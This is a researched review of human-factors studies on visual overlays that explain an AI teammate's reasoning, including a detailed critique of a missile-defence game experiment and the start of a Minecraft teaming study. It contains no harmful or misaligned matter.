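# Visual explanations of an AI teammate's reasoning: effects on operators' performance, trust, reliance and workload

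## What a visual explanation shows and how its effects are measured

A visual explanation is a set of marks on a screen, such as paths, icons, numbers or panels, that shows a person what an AI agent is doing or why. The agent is software that acts or recommends actions. Designers add these displays, also called overlays, to systems in which a person and an agent share a task, such as directing uncrewed vehicles or choosing a convoy's route. The person, called the operator, can accept, correct or override the agent. Most of the research belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and military laboratories have paid for much of it. In most of the experiments, the experimenters script the agent's behaviour and errors in advance, so they know when the operator should overrule it.

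Suppose an operator is supervising several uncrewed vehicles on a map, and an agent recommends sending a distant vehicle to a target when another is much closer. If the screen shows only the positions and the recommendation, the operator has to guess whether the agent is using information that the map leaves out about the closer vehicle or has made a mistake. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents a kind of overlay, credited to Kilgore and Voshell, in which the size of each icon shows how soon the vehicle could arrive and its opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the job. With such an overlay, the closest vehicle would appear large but faint, and the operator could see at a glance that it would arrive first but lacks the equipment for the task.

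Here the agent is right, and the overlay saves the operator from a needless override. But suppose the agent's equipment list is out of date, and the closest vehicle received the right sensor that morning. An operator who knows this can spot the error from the faint icon, but one who is unaware of it or busy may take the icon as a good reason to accept bad advice. Researchers therefore study whether such overlays help operators follow an agent when it is right and override it when it is wrong, and how much attention and time the display takes.

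### Situation awareness and the SAT model

Many of these displays draw on the theory of situation awareness in Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening (level 1), understanding it (level 2) and predicting what comes next (level 3). *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) illustrates the levels with an air traffic controller, who first perceives which aircraft are in the airspace and where, then understands where each one is going and how the weather affects it, and finally predicts whether two courses will cross. A gap at any level can lead to a bad decision. Endsley named attention and working memory as critical limits on how much of the situation a person can take in.

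An agent that takes over the work can weaken the operator's awareness. Green and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. Awareness also doesn't guarantee a good decision. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance, so a display could improve operators' awareness without improving their performance much.

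Chen and colleagues based the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, and the SAT levels describe what an agent should show. At level 1, the display shows the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it considers. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including the chances of success and the uncertainty in those predictions. In this model, agent transparency is how well the interface lets the operator understand the agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, uses "transparency" more narrowly, for disclosing information, and "explainability" for clarifying it. Papers on the SAT model tend to call both transparency.

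The interface for a simulated robotic mule includes an example of each level. The mule carries supplies for an infantry squad, and a soldier monitors its decisions on a small display. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes the interface, and *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) adds detail on its symbols. The table lists the interface alongside displays that Chen and colleagues suggested in 2014 for planning the movements of uncrewed vehicles.

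| Information | Robotic mule | Vehicle planning |
|---|---|---|
| SAT level 1: what the agent is doing | Its location, remaining resources and current goal | A dashed line for a proposed route, which turns solid when the operator confirms the plan |
| SAT level 2: why | An icon for the factor that weighs most in its choice, such as time | Blocks of fuel that each plan would use, with a red line at the refuelling limit |
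| SAT level 3: what it expects next | Red blocks for predicted resource use: one for low, two for moderate, three for severe | A timeline of how long each vehicle needs for its part of the plan |
| Uncertainty | A half-transparent block beside a solid one: low use is certain, moderate use possible | Wide margins around a projected path |

Unlike Endsley's levels, the SAT levels do not build on one another. Chen and colleagues note that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasoning. Experiments seldom test such combinations. In the five studies Bhaskara reviewed, each richer display typically kept everything from the simpler one and added to it. If operators do better with the fullest display, the cause could be the last item added or the combination of all the items.

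The same label can also cover different content. Of the studies Bhaskara classes as "high transparency", one showed the resources that a route would consume, while another showed how old the agent's information was. Some experimenters include uncertainty in level 3 and others test it as a separate condition, so two studies of "level 3" may have tested rather different screens.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues revised the SAT model in 2018 so that information passes both ways between the operator and the agent. In the revised version, called the Dynamic SAT model, the operator should be able to correct the agent's priorities or tell it to ignore a constraint, and the agent should show what it has registered of the operator's tasks. The experiments they review mostly tested the older, one-way version, in which the operator only reads what the agent displays.

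### Informing, instructing and adding facts

The SAT levels classify an overlay by its subject, not by how strongly it steers the operator. *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) separates descriptive explanations, which inform the operator's own decision, from prescriptive ones, which guide the operator towards a particular choice. In the paper's missile-defence game, a descriptive overlay draws the path of each missile, and the player still has to work out which missiles will hit a city. A prescriptive overlay puts a red triangle on every missile that the agent classes as a threat, so the player can fire straight away but will also fire at any missile the agent has wrongly marked.

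The line between description and instruction is not sharp. Daronnat and colleagues classify an overlay as descriptive although it numbers the missiles in the order the player should target them, which many people would call an instruction.

It also matters whether an overlay reveals the agent's reasoning or adds facts about the world. An overlay that would still be useful with the agent switched off, such as one showing a missile's path, adds facts about the world. A line that joins the targets in the order the agent will aim at them reveals the agent's reasoning. Many experiments mix the two kinds of content in one display. When performance then improves, the operators may have understood the agent better, or they may only have had more facts to decide with.

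An agent's reasons are hard to separate from information about the situation because a reason usually cites a fact. Two experiments by Wright and colleagues, which Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues review, show the problem. Participants guided a simulated convoy of robotic vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader recommended changes of route. One condition gave only the recommendation. Another added the reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third added both the reason and the age of the report it was based on. The fog message explained the recommendation, but it also told participants about conditions on the road.

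The experimenters also varied how much participants knew about the routes. In one experiment, participants had information about their original route but not the alternative, and the short reason improved their choices and reduced complacency (accepting the agent's output without enough checking). In the other, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons brought little benefit and appeared to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. Part of the gain in the experiment with less information may therefore have come from the new information in the fog report, but this is only tentative evidence because the comparison is between two separate experiments.

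### The measures and what each can miss

The most obvious measures are task scores, such as the number of targets hit, correct routes chosen or good plans selected. They measure the operator and the agent together, so an inattentive operator can score well with a good agent. Suppose a scripted agent recommends one of two plans on 100 occasions and is right on 80 of them. An operator who accepts every recommendation makes 80 correct decisions. Another operator, who overrides 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations but also 15 of the 80 right ones, also makes 80 correct decisions (65 + 15). Their scores are the same even though only the second operator caught any of the agent's errors.

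Chen and colleagues sort decisions by whether the agent was right and what the operator did, using terms from signal detection theory, a method for analysing choices under uncertainty. Accepting right advice is a hit, and overriding it is a miss. Accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, and overriding it is a correct rejection. If the task has more than two options, the operator can also replace wrong advice with another wrong choice, which Chen and colleagues count separately. Appropriate reliance means many hits and many correct rejections. An experiment has to report both rates to show it, because an overlay that simply made people more willing to accept any advice would also raise the hit rate.

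Response time is easy to record, but a slow decision may mean either that the operator checked the plan carefully or that the panel took a long time to read. In one planning experiment that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues review, participants with the fullest display took longer but also performed best, so response time alone would have understated the display's value.

Trust is the operator's attitude towards the agent, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Daronnat and colleagues asked players how far they agreed with the sentence "I can trust the agent" on a seven-point scale. A high rating is desirable only if the agent deserves it. Reliance is the operator's behaviour, specifically how often or how long they let the agent's action or advice stand. When the agent makes discrete recommendations, researchers count how many the operator accepts. When control is continuous, they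 can time how long the operator holds the controls, and a longer time means less reliance. Such a total does not show whether the operator took over at the right moments.

The standard questionnaire for workload, the mental effort that a task demands, is the NASA-TLX. After a task, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly the task went, commonly from 0 to 100. The raw score is the average of the six ratings. An operator who gives 70, 10, 65, 60, 25 and 40 has a raw score of 270 ÷ 6 = 45. With a new overlay, the same operator might give 85, 10, 80, 60, 10 and 25. Mental demand and time pressure have each risen by 15 points, but frustration and the sense of having done badly have each fallen by 15, so the raw score is still 45. The score can therefore stay the same even when a new display is harder to read but more pleasant to use.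 Because operators give their ratings after the task, the ratings may also miss a few seconds of overload in an otherwise calm session. Some experimenters add physiological signals or a second task to detect what the ratings miss.

Situation awareness has two well-known tests, and their results disagree. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation at unpredictable moments, hides the display and asks factual questions. The operator of the robotic mule might have to say what the robot is doing, why, and how much of its supplies it will have left on arrival. The experimenter then compares the answers with the state of the simulation, separately for each level of situation awareness.

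*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that SAGAT detected the expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that applied it as intended. Those figures come from a meta-analysis by Endsley, who devised the technique, but the reviewers also found more evidence of validity for SAGAT than for competing techniques. However, writing good questions takes a detailed analysis of the task, real missions can rarely be paused to ask them, and the earlier reviews disagree on whether the interruptions disturb performance. If the questions are all about the agent, the test will not detect that an operator has followed the robot closely but lost track of everything around it.

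The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to rate the demand on their attention (D), the attention they have available (S) and their understanding of the situation (U). Researchers commonly combine these ratings as U − (D − S). An operator who rates understanding at 5, demand at 4 and supply at 4 scores 5. If a busier screen raises only the demand rating, to 6, the score drops to 3 even though the operator's understanding has not changed. Green and colleagues report that SART is frequently criticized for largely measuring workload, and they cite a meta-analysis in which it failed to predict scores on factual questions. However, SART is attractive for online studies and live exercises because it is inexpensive and does not interrupt the task. Self-ratings are also a particular problem when studying explanations, because operators do not know what they have missed and a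 fluent display may leave them feeling well informed.

### Two opposing predictions

The argument for overlays depends on operators catching errors. Chen and colleagues expect a transparent display to help operators judge how reliable the agent is, which should bring their trust into line with its actual performance and help them decide when to use it. In an example from Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, an agent shows that its plan is based on three constraints. The operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters, and can tell the agent to drop it. Without the explanation, the operator might never have realised that the plan could be better. The example depends on the operator knowing something the agent doesn't, and operators whose only source of information is the agent's display have much less to check it against.

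Chen and colleagues state explicitly that an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. An overlay that lowers trust in a poor agent is therefore working as intended.

An overlay may instead make the team perform worse, for example by taking the operator's attention from the task. Theories of limited attention imply that operators have less time to watch the road or the sky when they are reading an explanation. Chen and colleagues themselves expected workload to rise with the amount of information, although they thought a display that does some of the operator's calculations could offset part of the rise. They also discuss an icon by de Visser and colleagues that uses panels and colours to show five kinds of evidence about trust. Operators would have to memorise many combinations, some of them nearly identical. Higher workload may also reduce awareness. In *Divergence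 in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose in an inspection task with uncrewed vehicles. Their result concerns workload in general and does not show that an overlay would add enough workload to matter.

An overlay could also do harm by making advice more persuasive than it deserves to be. Recommendations have some influence even without an explanation. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite a flight-planning study in which 36% of the participants who saw a poor recommendation before exploring the options themselves went on to choose it. Showing a reason might weaken that influence by giving people something to test. It could equally strengthen the influence, because a plausible reason is easier to accept than to investigate, particularly for someone with other tasks to do.

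Early experiments gave some support to both sides. Bhaskara found that showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that adding more information made it worse in some studies. The findings on trust were inconsistent. Trust rose only after the display included uncertainty in one experiment, but adding uncertainty did not raise it further in another.

Trust ratings cannot show which prediction is right, because how much operators trust an agent can differ from how much they rely on it. A busy operator may doubt the agent but accept its action for lack of time to find a better one. Operators may also override an agent they trust when the overlay shows them a decisive fact. In the convoy experiment with scarce information, participants who received the short reason expressed less trust in RoboLeader than those who received no reason or the longest report, but they behaved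 less complacently and chose routes better.

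## Six overlays compared in a missile-defence game

Most tests of the SAT model add each new level of information to the one before, so they cannot show what each level does alone. A study at the University of Strathclyde avoided this problem by giving each group of players just one overlay. It was the last of four experiments in Daronnat's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration*, and Daronnat and colleagues published a shorter account as a conference paper in 2022. The numbers in the two accounts match, but some of the conclusions contradict each other.

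The researchers recruited 180 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and divided them into six groups of 30, one for each overlay. The players were aged 18 to 34, and most were confident gamers. They played on their own computers, and the whole experiment took about 40 minutes.

### The game, the agent and the overlays

The game is a version of *Missile Command*, an arcade game from 1980. Missiles fall from the top of the screen towards four cities at the bottom. The player steers a crosshair with the arrow keys and fires a projectile with the space bar. The projectile flies to the chosen spot and explodes, destroying any missile within a small circle. In this experiment, 30% of the missiles were harmless because they were on course to miss the cities.

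An aiming agent could steer the crosshair, but the player could take over at any moment, and only the player could fire. The crosshair was white while the agent steered it and yellow while the player did. The agent was a scripted program that the researchers set to make the right decision 80% of the time. Otherwise, it either aimed at a harmless missile or ignored one that was heading for a city. To catch these errors, a player had to work out where each missile would land, and some of the overlays could help with that.

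| Overlay | What it drew | SAT level | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat shapes | A red triangle on each missile that the agent classed as a threat, and a green polygon on each one it classed as harmless | 1 | Prescriptive |
| Priority numbers | A number on each missile for the order in which to shoot | 1 | Descriptive |
| Threat prioritisation | A red square on each threat, larger and more opaque the more urgent the target | 2 | Prescriptive |
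| Missile paths | The course of each missile | 2 | Descriptive |
| Agent's plan | Lines joining the missiles in the order in which the agent would aim at them | 3 | Prescriptive |
| Performance graph | The current level of performance and whether it was improving | 3 | Descriptive |

Each overlay covered only five targets at a time to keep the designs comparable, but the overlays still differ in much more than their SAT level. Daronnat assigns the missile paths to level 2, the agent's reasoning, because a missile's course is the reason to aim at it. But the course is a fact about the missile, not the agent, so if the agent goes after a harmless missile, operators can see from the path that it is wrong but not why. The performance graph contains nothing about any particular missile, so it can serve as a rough control for the effect of having something extra on the screen.

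Every player completed four sessions: alone, with the aiming agent, with the overlay, and with both. Each session had an easy level and a hard level, both lasting 120 seconds. In the session with only the overlay, the player did all the aiming, while the software still marked threats, numbered targets or drew its plan. Neither account makes clear whether the overlays contained the agent's usual errors in that session.

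The accounts also differ on the order of the sessions. According to the thesis, the researchers varied the order of all four, but according to the paper, everyone played the unaided session first and only the order of the other three varied. If the paper is right, practice could explain part of any improvement over the unaided session. The practice effect was probably small, since the group with the performance graph hardly improved.

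### How the researchers scored the game

The main scores measure how well players told threats from harmless missiles. Threat precision is the share of the destroyed missiles that were threats:

threat precision = threats destroyed ÷ (threats destroyed + harmless missiles destroyed)

Threat recall is the share of the threats that the player destroyed:

threat recall = threats destroyed ÷ all threats that appeared

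F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 54 missiles appear, 38 of them threats and 16 harmless. A selective player destroys 27 threats and 3 harmless missiles. Precision is 27 ÷ 30 = 0.90, recall is 27 ÷ 38 = 0.71, and F1 is 0.79. Another player shoots at almost everything and destroys 34 threats and 14 harmless missiles. Precision falls to 34 ÷ 48 = 0.71, recall rises to 34 ÷ 38 = 0.89, and F1 is again 0.79.

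The selective player let 11 missiles through to the cities and the other player only 4, so players with equal F1 scores can differ widely in how well they protect the cities. F1 penalises a shot at a harmless missile as heavily as a missed threat, although the wasted shot takes only a little of the player's time. It is also unclear how hard players tried to avoid such shots, because Daronnat writes in the thesis's general methods chapter that players in all four experiments were told to destroy all incoming missiles.

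To compare the groups, the researchers subtracted each player's score in the unaided session from that player's score in another session. A player who scored 0.70 alone and 0.75 with an overlay has a relative score of +0.05.

### The overlays without the aiming agent

The table gives each group's average F1. The accounts do not list unaided scores separately, but subtracting the change from the score with the overlay gives them to within about 0.01.

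| Overlay | F1 alone (calculated) | F1 with overlay only | Change | F1 with agent and overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority numbers | 0.73 | 0.78 | +0.05 | 0.84 |
| Threat prioritisation | 0.73 | 0.77 | +0.04 | 0.83 |
| Missile paths | 0.71 | 0.75 | +0.04 | 0.83 |
| Performance graph | 0.72 | 0.73 | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| Threat shapes | 0.83 | 0.79 | −0.04 | 0.83 |
| Agent's plan | 0.74 | 0.66 | −0.08 | 0.81 |

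The gains are modest. Priority numbers raised recall by 0.04 (one or two more threats destroyed out of 38) and precision by 0.05. The missile paths also raised precision by 0.05, as one would expect, since they show whether a missile will hit a city. Threat prioritisation raised recall the most, by 0.07, but hardly changed precision, so players who had it hit more threats without becoming much better at leaving harmless missiles alone.

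The plan overlay hurt performance the most. Recall fell by 0.09, or between three and four threats out of 38, while precision barely changed. The group's recall score was significantly worse than every other group's except the one with threat shapes.

The result for threat shapes is much harder to interpret because that group was unusually good before it saw any overlay. Its unaided F1 was about 0.83, compared with 0.71 to 0.74 for the other groups. A group that does very well in one session partly by luck will tend to do less well in the next, with or without an overlay. With the overlay, the group still had the highest F1 of the six, so the overlay looks harmful only in comparison with the group's own unaided score.

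The same imbalance affects one of the study's main findings. Daronnat and colleagues report that relative precision was significantly higher with priority numbers than with threat shapes, but absolute precision was 0.90 with the numbers and 0.92 with the shapes. The numbers group improved from about 0.85, while the shapes group started at about 0.93 and had little room to improve. Adjusting for each player's unaided score would have made the comparison fairer, but neither account includes such an analysis.

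The drop with the plan overlay does not have this weakness, because that group's unaided score was ordinary and its score with the overlay was by far the lowest of the six.

### The overlays with the aiming agent

With the aiming agent but no overlay, the average F1 was 0.83 at each of the three SAT levels. The accounts of this session combine the two groups at each level. With both the agent and an overlay, the averages ranged from 0.81 to 0.84. The gap between the best and worst overlays was 0.03, compared with 0.13 without the agent. An overall test of the changes in recall was significant (p = 0.03), but no two overlays differed significantly.

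The changes in precision did differ between groups. The group with threat shapes lost 0.10 from its unaided score, a significantly worse change than in each of the other five groups. It still had the highest precision of any group in this session, 0.83, again because it had started from a high unaided score.

The overlays may have added so little partly because the agent was already fairly transparent. It steered a visible crosshair, so players could see what it was aiming at. An earlier laboratory experiment with the same game suggests that people learn a good deal from watching an agent work. In *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021), 30 people played with agents that hit about 70% of the missiles on their own. One agent always erred in the same direction, such as above and to the right of the target, while another erred at random. With the predictable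 agent, players spent about 5 seconds correcting the aim instead of 11, trusted the agent more, reported less workload and scored better. They had no overlay to explain the errors, but they could learn a consistent error and compensate for it.

In the overlay study, the agent's errors followed no such pattern, and players seem to have left many of them uncorrected. The agent raised threat recall considerably, for example from 0.65 to 0.87 in the groups that tested level 2 overlays. But it lowered threat precision at every level, including from 0.85 to 0.79 in those same groups. The likely reason is that players fired at harmless missiles because the agent had aimed at them. No overlay brought precision back to the unaided level. Even the group that could see every missile's path scored 0.82 with the agent, compared with about 0.85 without it.

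This is the study's closest evidence on whether overlays help people catch an agent's mistakes, and it is discouraging. It is still indirect, since players may have recognised a harmless missile and shot at it anyway because they lost so little by firing. The researchers scripted the errors and logged who was steering, so they could have checked whether players took over when the agent was wrong, but neither account reports such a check.

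### Control time and trust

Reliance is measured by the time a player spent steering the crosshair when the agent was available, and more steering means less reliance. Players rated the statement "I can trust the agent" on a seven-point scale, both with the agent alone and with the agent and the overlay. The change in trust is the difference between these ratings. In the table, the control times for the agent alone are averages over the two groups at each SAT level.

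| Overlay | Control time, agent only | Control time, agent and overlay | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat shapes | 22.4 s | 23.8 s | −0.52 |
| Priority numbers | 22.4 s | 19.6 s | −0.07 |
| Threat prioritisation | 19.6 s | 23.8 s | −0.07 |
| Missile paths | 19.6 s | 22.7 s | −0.20 |
| Agent's plan | 17.0 s | 16.7 s | +0.38 |
| Performance graph | 17.0 s | 16.7 s | +0.29 |

Both accounts report that players with the plan overlay relied on the agent significantly more than players with threat shapes, threat prioritisation or missile paths. Most of this difference seems to have existed before the overlay appeared. The two level 3 groups already steered for only 17.0 seconds on average when they had the agent and no overlay, and the overlays lowered that by a fraction of a second.

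The shift was larger in the two level 2 groups, whose players steered for three or four seconds longer once they had an overlay. They may have been using the overlay to correct the agent. If so, the corrections did not improve their F1 score, which was 0.83 with and without the overlay. The researchers did not test the change in steering time for significance.

Trust fell most with threat shapes, by about half a point, and the change differed significantly from the rise in the plan group. The overlay may have corrected an overly favourable view of the agent, so the drop is not necessarily a fault in the overlay. The agent was wrong one time in five, and a red triangle on a missile that is clearly going to miss makes the error easy to see. Players without the overlay could more easily have mistaken the same error for a reasonable choice. The study can't confirm this explanation because it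 didn't measure how reliable players thought the agent was.

The trust question was also ambiguous, because "the agent" could mean either the overlay or the aiming agent when both were present, as Daronnat acknowledges. In the overlay-only session, there was no aiming agent to rate. Daronnat and colleagues nonetheless state in the abstract that level 2 overlays increased trust. The higher ratings for level 2 than for level 1 come from the overlay-only session (4.27 and 4.75, against 3.25 and 3.72). When the aiming agent was present, adding either level 2 overlay slightly lowered trust.

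Players also rated how well they knew what the agent was trying to do, why, and what it would do next. Neither account discusses these ratings, though they are the most direct evidence on whether the overlays explained anything. The average rating for knowing what the agent would do next was 4.7 with the plan overlay, whereas the two level 3 groups had averaged 3.9 with the agent alone. With missile paths, it was 3.7, compared with 4.3 for the level 2 groups without an overlay, and the ratings for "what" and "why" were also lower. This fits the view that the paths show information about the world and not about the agent. But players gave a higher rating for knowing why the agent acted when they had the performance graph, which contains no reasons, so the ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of being well informed.

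### Did the overlays overload the players?

Daronnat concludes that overlays can "overload users and lead to sub-optimal behaviours". The scores with the plan overlay support the claim about sub-optimal behaviours, but there is little evidence of overload, in the sense that the display required more attention than players could give.

With only an overlay, the groups' NASA-TLX workload scores changed by −1.6 to +0.7 points from the unaided session on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between groups (p = 0.82). With both an overlay and the aiming agent, workload fell by 4 to 10 points in every group, again with no significant difference between groups (p = 0.14). The plan group destroyed fewer threats with its overlay, but its average workload was about 58 both with the overlay and unaided.

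The ratings do not rule out overload, because they can miss brief peaks. Players already rated mental demand at about 17 out of 21 on average when they played alone, which left little room for an increase. Their ratings of situation awareness also fell most with the plan overlay, by about 10 points, although the six groups did not differ significantly on this measure (p = 0.26).

Players with the plan overlay chose between threats and harmless missiles about as well as before, but they missed more often. The number of missiles they destroyed per shot fired fell by 0.11, to 0.49. With the other five overlays, the change was between −0.03 and +0.05.

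Several features of the overlay could have spoiled their aim without causing overload in general:

- The lines crossed the empty sky between missiles and may have hidden the missiles or drawn the eye away from them.
- Players may have hurried along the route and fired before the crosshair was in place.
- The plan belonged to an agent that was not steering in this session. An order that suits a program may be awkward for a person using arrow keys.

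The results with the aiming agent fit these explanations. When the agent did the steering, the plan group made 0.08 more hits per shot than it did unaided, which matched the average gain for the level 3 groups with the agent alone. A plan seems to do less harm when the agent that made it also carries it out. To separate clutter from bad guidance, researchers could add a group that sees the same number of lines drawn between random missiles. If those players missed as often, the misses would be due to clutter rather than bad guidance.

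### Problems with the statistics

Some of the reported test results are impossible for groups of 30. The researchers compared control times with the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every value in one group with every value in the other and counts how often the first is higher. Two groups of 30 make 30 × 30 = 900 pairs, so this count, called U, cannot exceed 900. Both accounts give a U of 2,246 for the comparison between the plan and threat-shape groups.

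Each player was probably counted twice, once for the easy level and once for the hard one. Two groups of 60 values make 3,600 pairs, and the trust comparison's U of 1,263 is 35% of that, which matches the reported effect size of 0.35. The effect sizes for the performance tests also match groups of about 60.

Counting each player twice is a mistake because two results from one person are not independent. Someone who trusts the agent on the easy level will probably trust it on the hard level too. The test treats the second rating as if it came from a new person, so the p-values are too small and the evidence looks stronger than it is.

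The p-value reported for trust also seems not to have been corrected for the number of comparisons. Six groups form 15 pairs, and with so many tests some differences will look significant by chance. Daronnat reports using the Bonferroni correction, which here multiplies each p-value by 15. Both accounts give p = 0.0039 for the trust comparison, but a U of 1,263 from two groups of 60 produces a p-value of about 0.004 before any correction. Multiplied by 15, it becomes 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05. If each player counted only once and the pattern stayed the same, even the uncorrected value would be close to 0.05. The drop in trust with threat shapes therefore merits further research but is not an established effect.

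The differences in control time are also doubtful. The strongest, between the plan and threat-shape groups, has a reported p-value of 0.0004. Counting each player once would raise it to roughly 0.01, and the correction would then raise it to about 0.2. These estimates are cautious, since a player's second result adds some information.

The evidence for a fall in recall with the plan overlay is stronger. Even if the second result from each player added no information, recall would still be significantly lower in the plan group than in the groups with priority numbers, threat prioritisation and missile paths.

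The accounts also contain smaller errors. The thesis lists totals of 54 and 67 missiles for the two levels, but at the stated rates, 120-second levels would produce 72 and 90. The lower totals match the 90-second levels of an earlier experiment. One test statistic appears as −93, although the effect size implies a value near −4. These errors do not overturn the results, but they are a reason to check the raw data or repeat the study before relying on the smaller differences.

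### Conflicting conclusions

Daronnat gives conflicting accounts of whether the overlays helped. Daronnat writes at the start of the relevant chapter that players did not benefit significantly on any measure, but concludes at the end that players with missile paths or priority numbers performed significantly better than they did unaided. The reported tests cannot show which account is right, because they compare the groups with one another and not each group with its own unaided session. A significant difference between priority numbers and the plan could mean that the numbers helped, the plan did harm, or both. The averages suggest small gains from three overlays when players aimed for themselves, and almost none when the agent aimed.

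The conclusions about descriptive and prescriptive overlays are also inconsistent. Daronnat and colleagues favour descriptive overlays in the paper's abstract and conclusion. At the start of the discussion, they write that prescriptive explanations "provide a better overall support than descriptive ones", but a few paragraphs later they again report better performance with descriptive ones. The thesis is similarly inconsistent about reliance. In the general discussion, Daronnat associates descriptive overlays with more reliance and prescriptive ones with less. But players with the plan, a prescriptive overlay, had one of the two lowest control times, and those with missile paths, a descriptive one, steered for longer than most.

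Without the aiming agent, F1 scores rose by an average of 0.03 with the three descriptive overlays and fell by an average of 0.03 with the three prescriptive ones. However, the prescriptive average is negative only because of the plan, which seems to have disturbed players' aim, and the threat shapes, which were given to an unusually strong group. Threat prioritisation, the third prescriptive overlay, did as well as the missile paths.

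A more serious problem is that the study had only one overlay for each combination of level and type. If priority numbers did better than threat shapes, the type of guidance could be the cause, but numbers could equally be easier to read than coloured shapes, or an order of attack could be more useful than a list of threats. Researchers would need several designs of each type to draw conclusions about descriptive overlays in general. Daronnat also notes that nobody checked whether players experienced the overlays as descriptive or prescriptive.

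The SAT levels have the same weakness. Three independent coders sorted players' written comments by whether they concerned what was happening, why, or what would come next. Comments about "what" were the most common for all six overlays, including those meant to explain reasons or predictions. The coders agreed on that category barely more often than by chance, so the comments cannot show whether any overlay worked at its intended level. The paper's claim that level 1 overlays improved performance rests on only one overlay, priority numbers, because F1 fell in the group using the other level 1 overlay.

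Daronnat and colleagues report in their results section that players with threat shapes trusted the aiming agent less than players with the plan overlay did, but in their discussion they report the opposite. The ratings, 3.9 for threat shapes and 5.1 for the plan overlay, agree with the results section.

The paper ends with the remark that players responded better to descriptive overlays "even though this increased cognitive load". The workload ratings do not support the claim of increased load. Without the aiming agent, workload fell by an average of 0.5 points with descriptive overlays and 1.0 with prescriptive ones. With the agent, it fell slightly more with the descriptive overlays.

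## Showing the agent's decision rules while both partners act

In the missile-defence game, the player and the agent shared one crosshair, so the player could study an overlay while the agent steered. Other agents do their own part of the work while the operator does theirs. An operator who stops to read about such an agent stops working, and the agent may have moved on before they finish reading.

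The possible benefits also differ, because the operator usually has to coordinate with what the agent is doing rather than accept or reject a recommendation. A builder who knows that the agent is about to chop wood can fetch stone, and a cook who knows which way the agent will turn can keep out of its path. A display speeds up the team only if better coordination saves more time than reading the display takes.

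### A building partner in Minecraft

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested this trade-off in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. A participant and an agent had to complete a four-level house as quickly as possible. The house needed nearly 90 pieces, including planks, stone blocks, stairs and fences. The participant could do every task. The agent could chop wood, mine stone and craft planks and tools, but it could not build. It left spare materials in a shared chest. The participant could not send it messages.

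The researchers wrote the agent's rules by hand as two small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions leading to an outcome. The agent used the first tree to guess what the participant was doing and the second to choose its own next action based on that guess. For example, a simplified version of the second tree might send the agent to chop wood if the participant is mining and the chest doesn't hold enough. Each tree had four possible outcomes, and the second tree changed across the build's five phases.

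The experiments compared three displays, all of them visual:

- **No explanation:** the participant saw nothing about the agent's rules.
- **Status phrase:** a few words gave the current outcome of a tree, such as the material the agent was collecting.
- **Full tree:** a diagram showed all the questions and possible outcomes, with the active path highlighted.

In every condition, a second window showed the game from the agent's point of view, so participants without an explanation could still see what it was doing. In the SAT model, the status phrase is level 1 information, and the tree adds level 2, the reasons. Neither display forecasts the agent's behaviour, but someone who knows the rules can often work out what it will do next. The displayed trees controlled the agent, so the explanations were always accurate, which is hard to guarantee for agents that learn their behaviour.

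### What the displays taught people who only watched

The first experiment tested understanding without the pressure of doing the task. Forty-eight people watched about ten minutes of recorded play with each display and answered factual questions every two minutes, following the SAGAT method. The questions tested perception (e.g. how much wood the chest held), comprehension (e.g. whether the agent took that wood into account) and prediction (e.g. what the agent would do next).

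Neither display significantly changed perception. Both improved comprehension compared with no explanation (p < 0.05 for the phrase and p < 0.001 for the tree), and according to Paleja and colleagues' supplement, the tree improved it more than the phrase did (p < 0.05). Only the tree improved prediction (p < 0.05).

The tree contained many of the answers to the questions. A viewer could say whether the agent considered the wood in the chest just by remembering whether the diagram included it. The prediction questions required more reasoning, such as working out what would have to be true for the agent to mine cobblestone, but a viewer could answer those from the diagram too. The experiment therefore showed that people can read and remember a small decision tree when they have no other task.

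### Building with the agent

In the second experiment, 30 people worked with the agent. They were 18 to 23 years old and had all played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each participant built the house alone and then three times with the agent, using each display once, in random order. The researchers told participants that there were three different agents, although the program was the same each time. Half of the participants saw explanations only of how the agent chose its actions. The other half also saw the agent's guesses about what the participant was doing.

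The solo building times fell into two clusters, and the researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Everyone knew the controls, so even the novices were not beginners. The table combines the results of both experiments.

| Display, compared with no explanation | Comprehension | Prediction | Novices' building | Experts' building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
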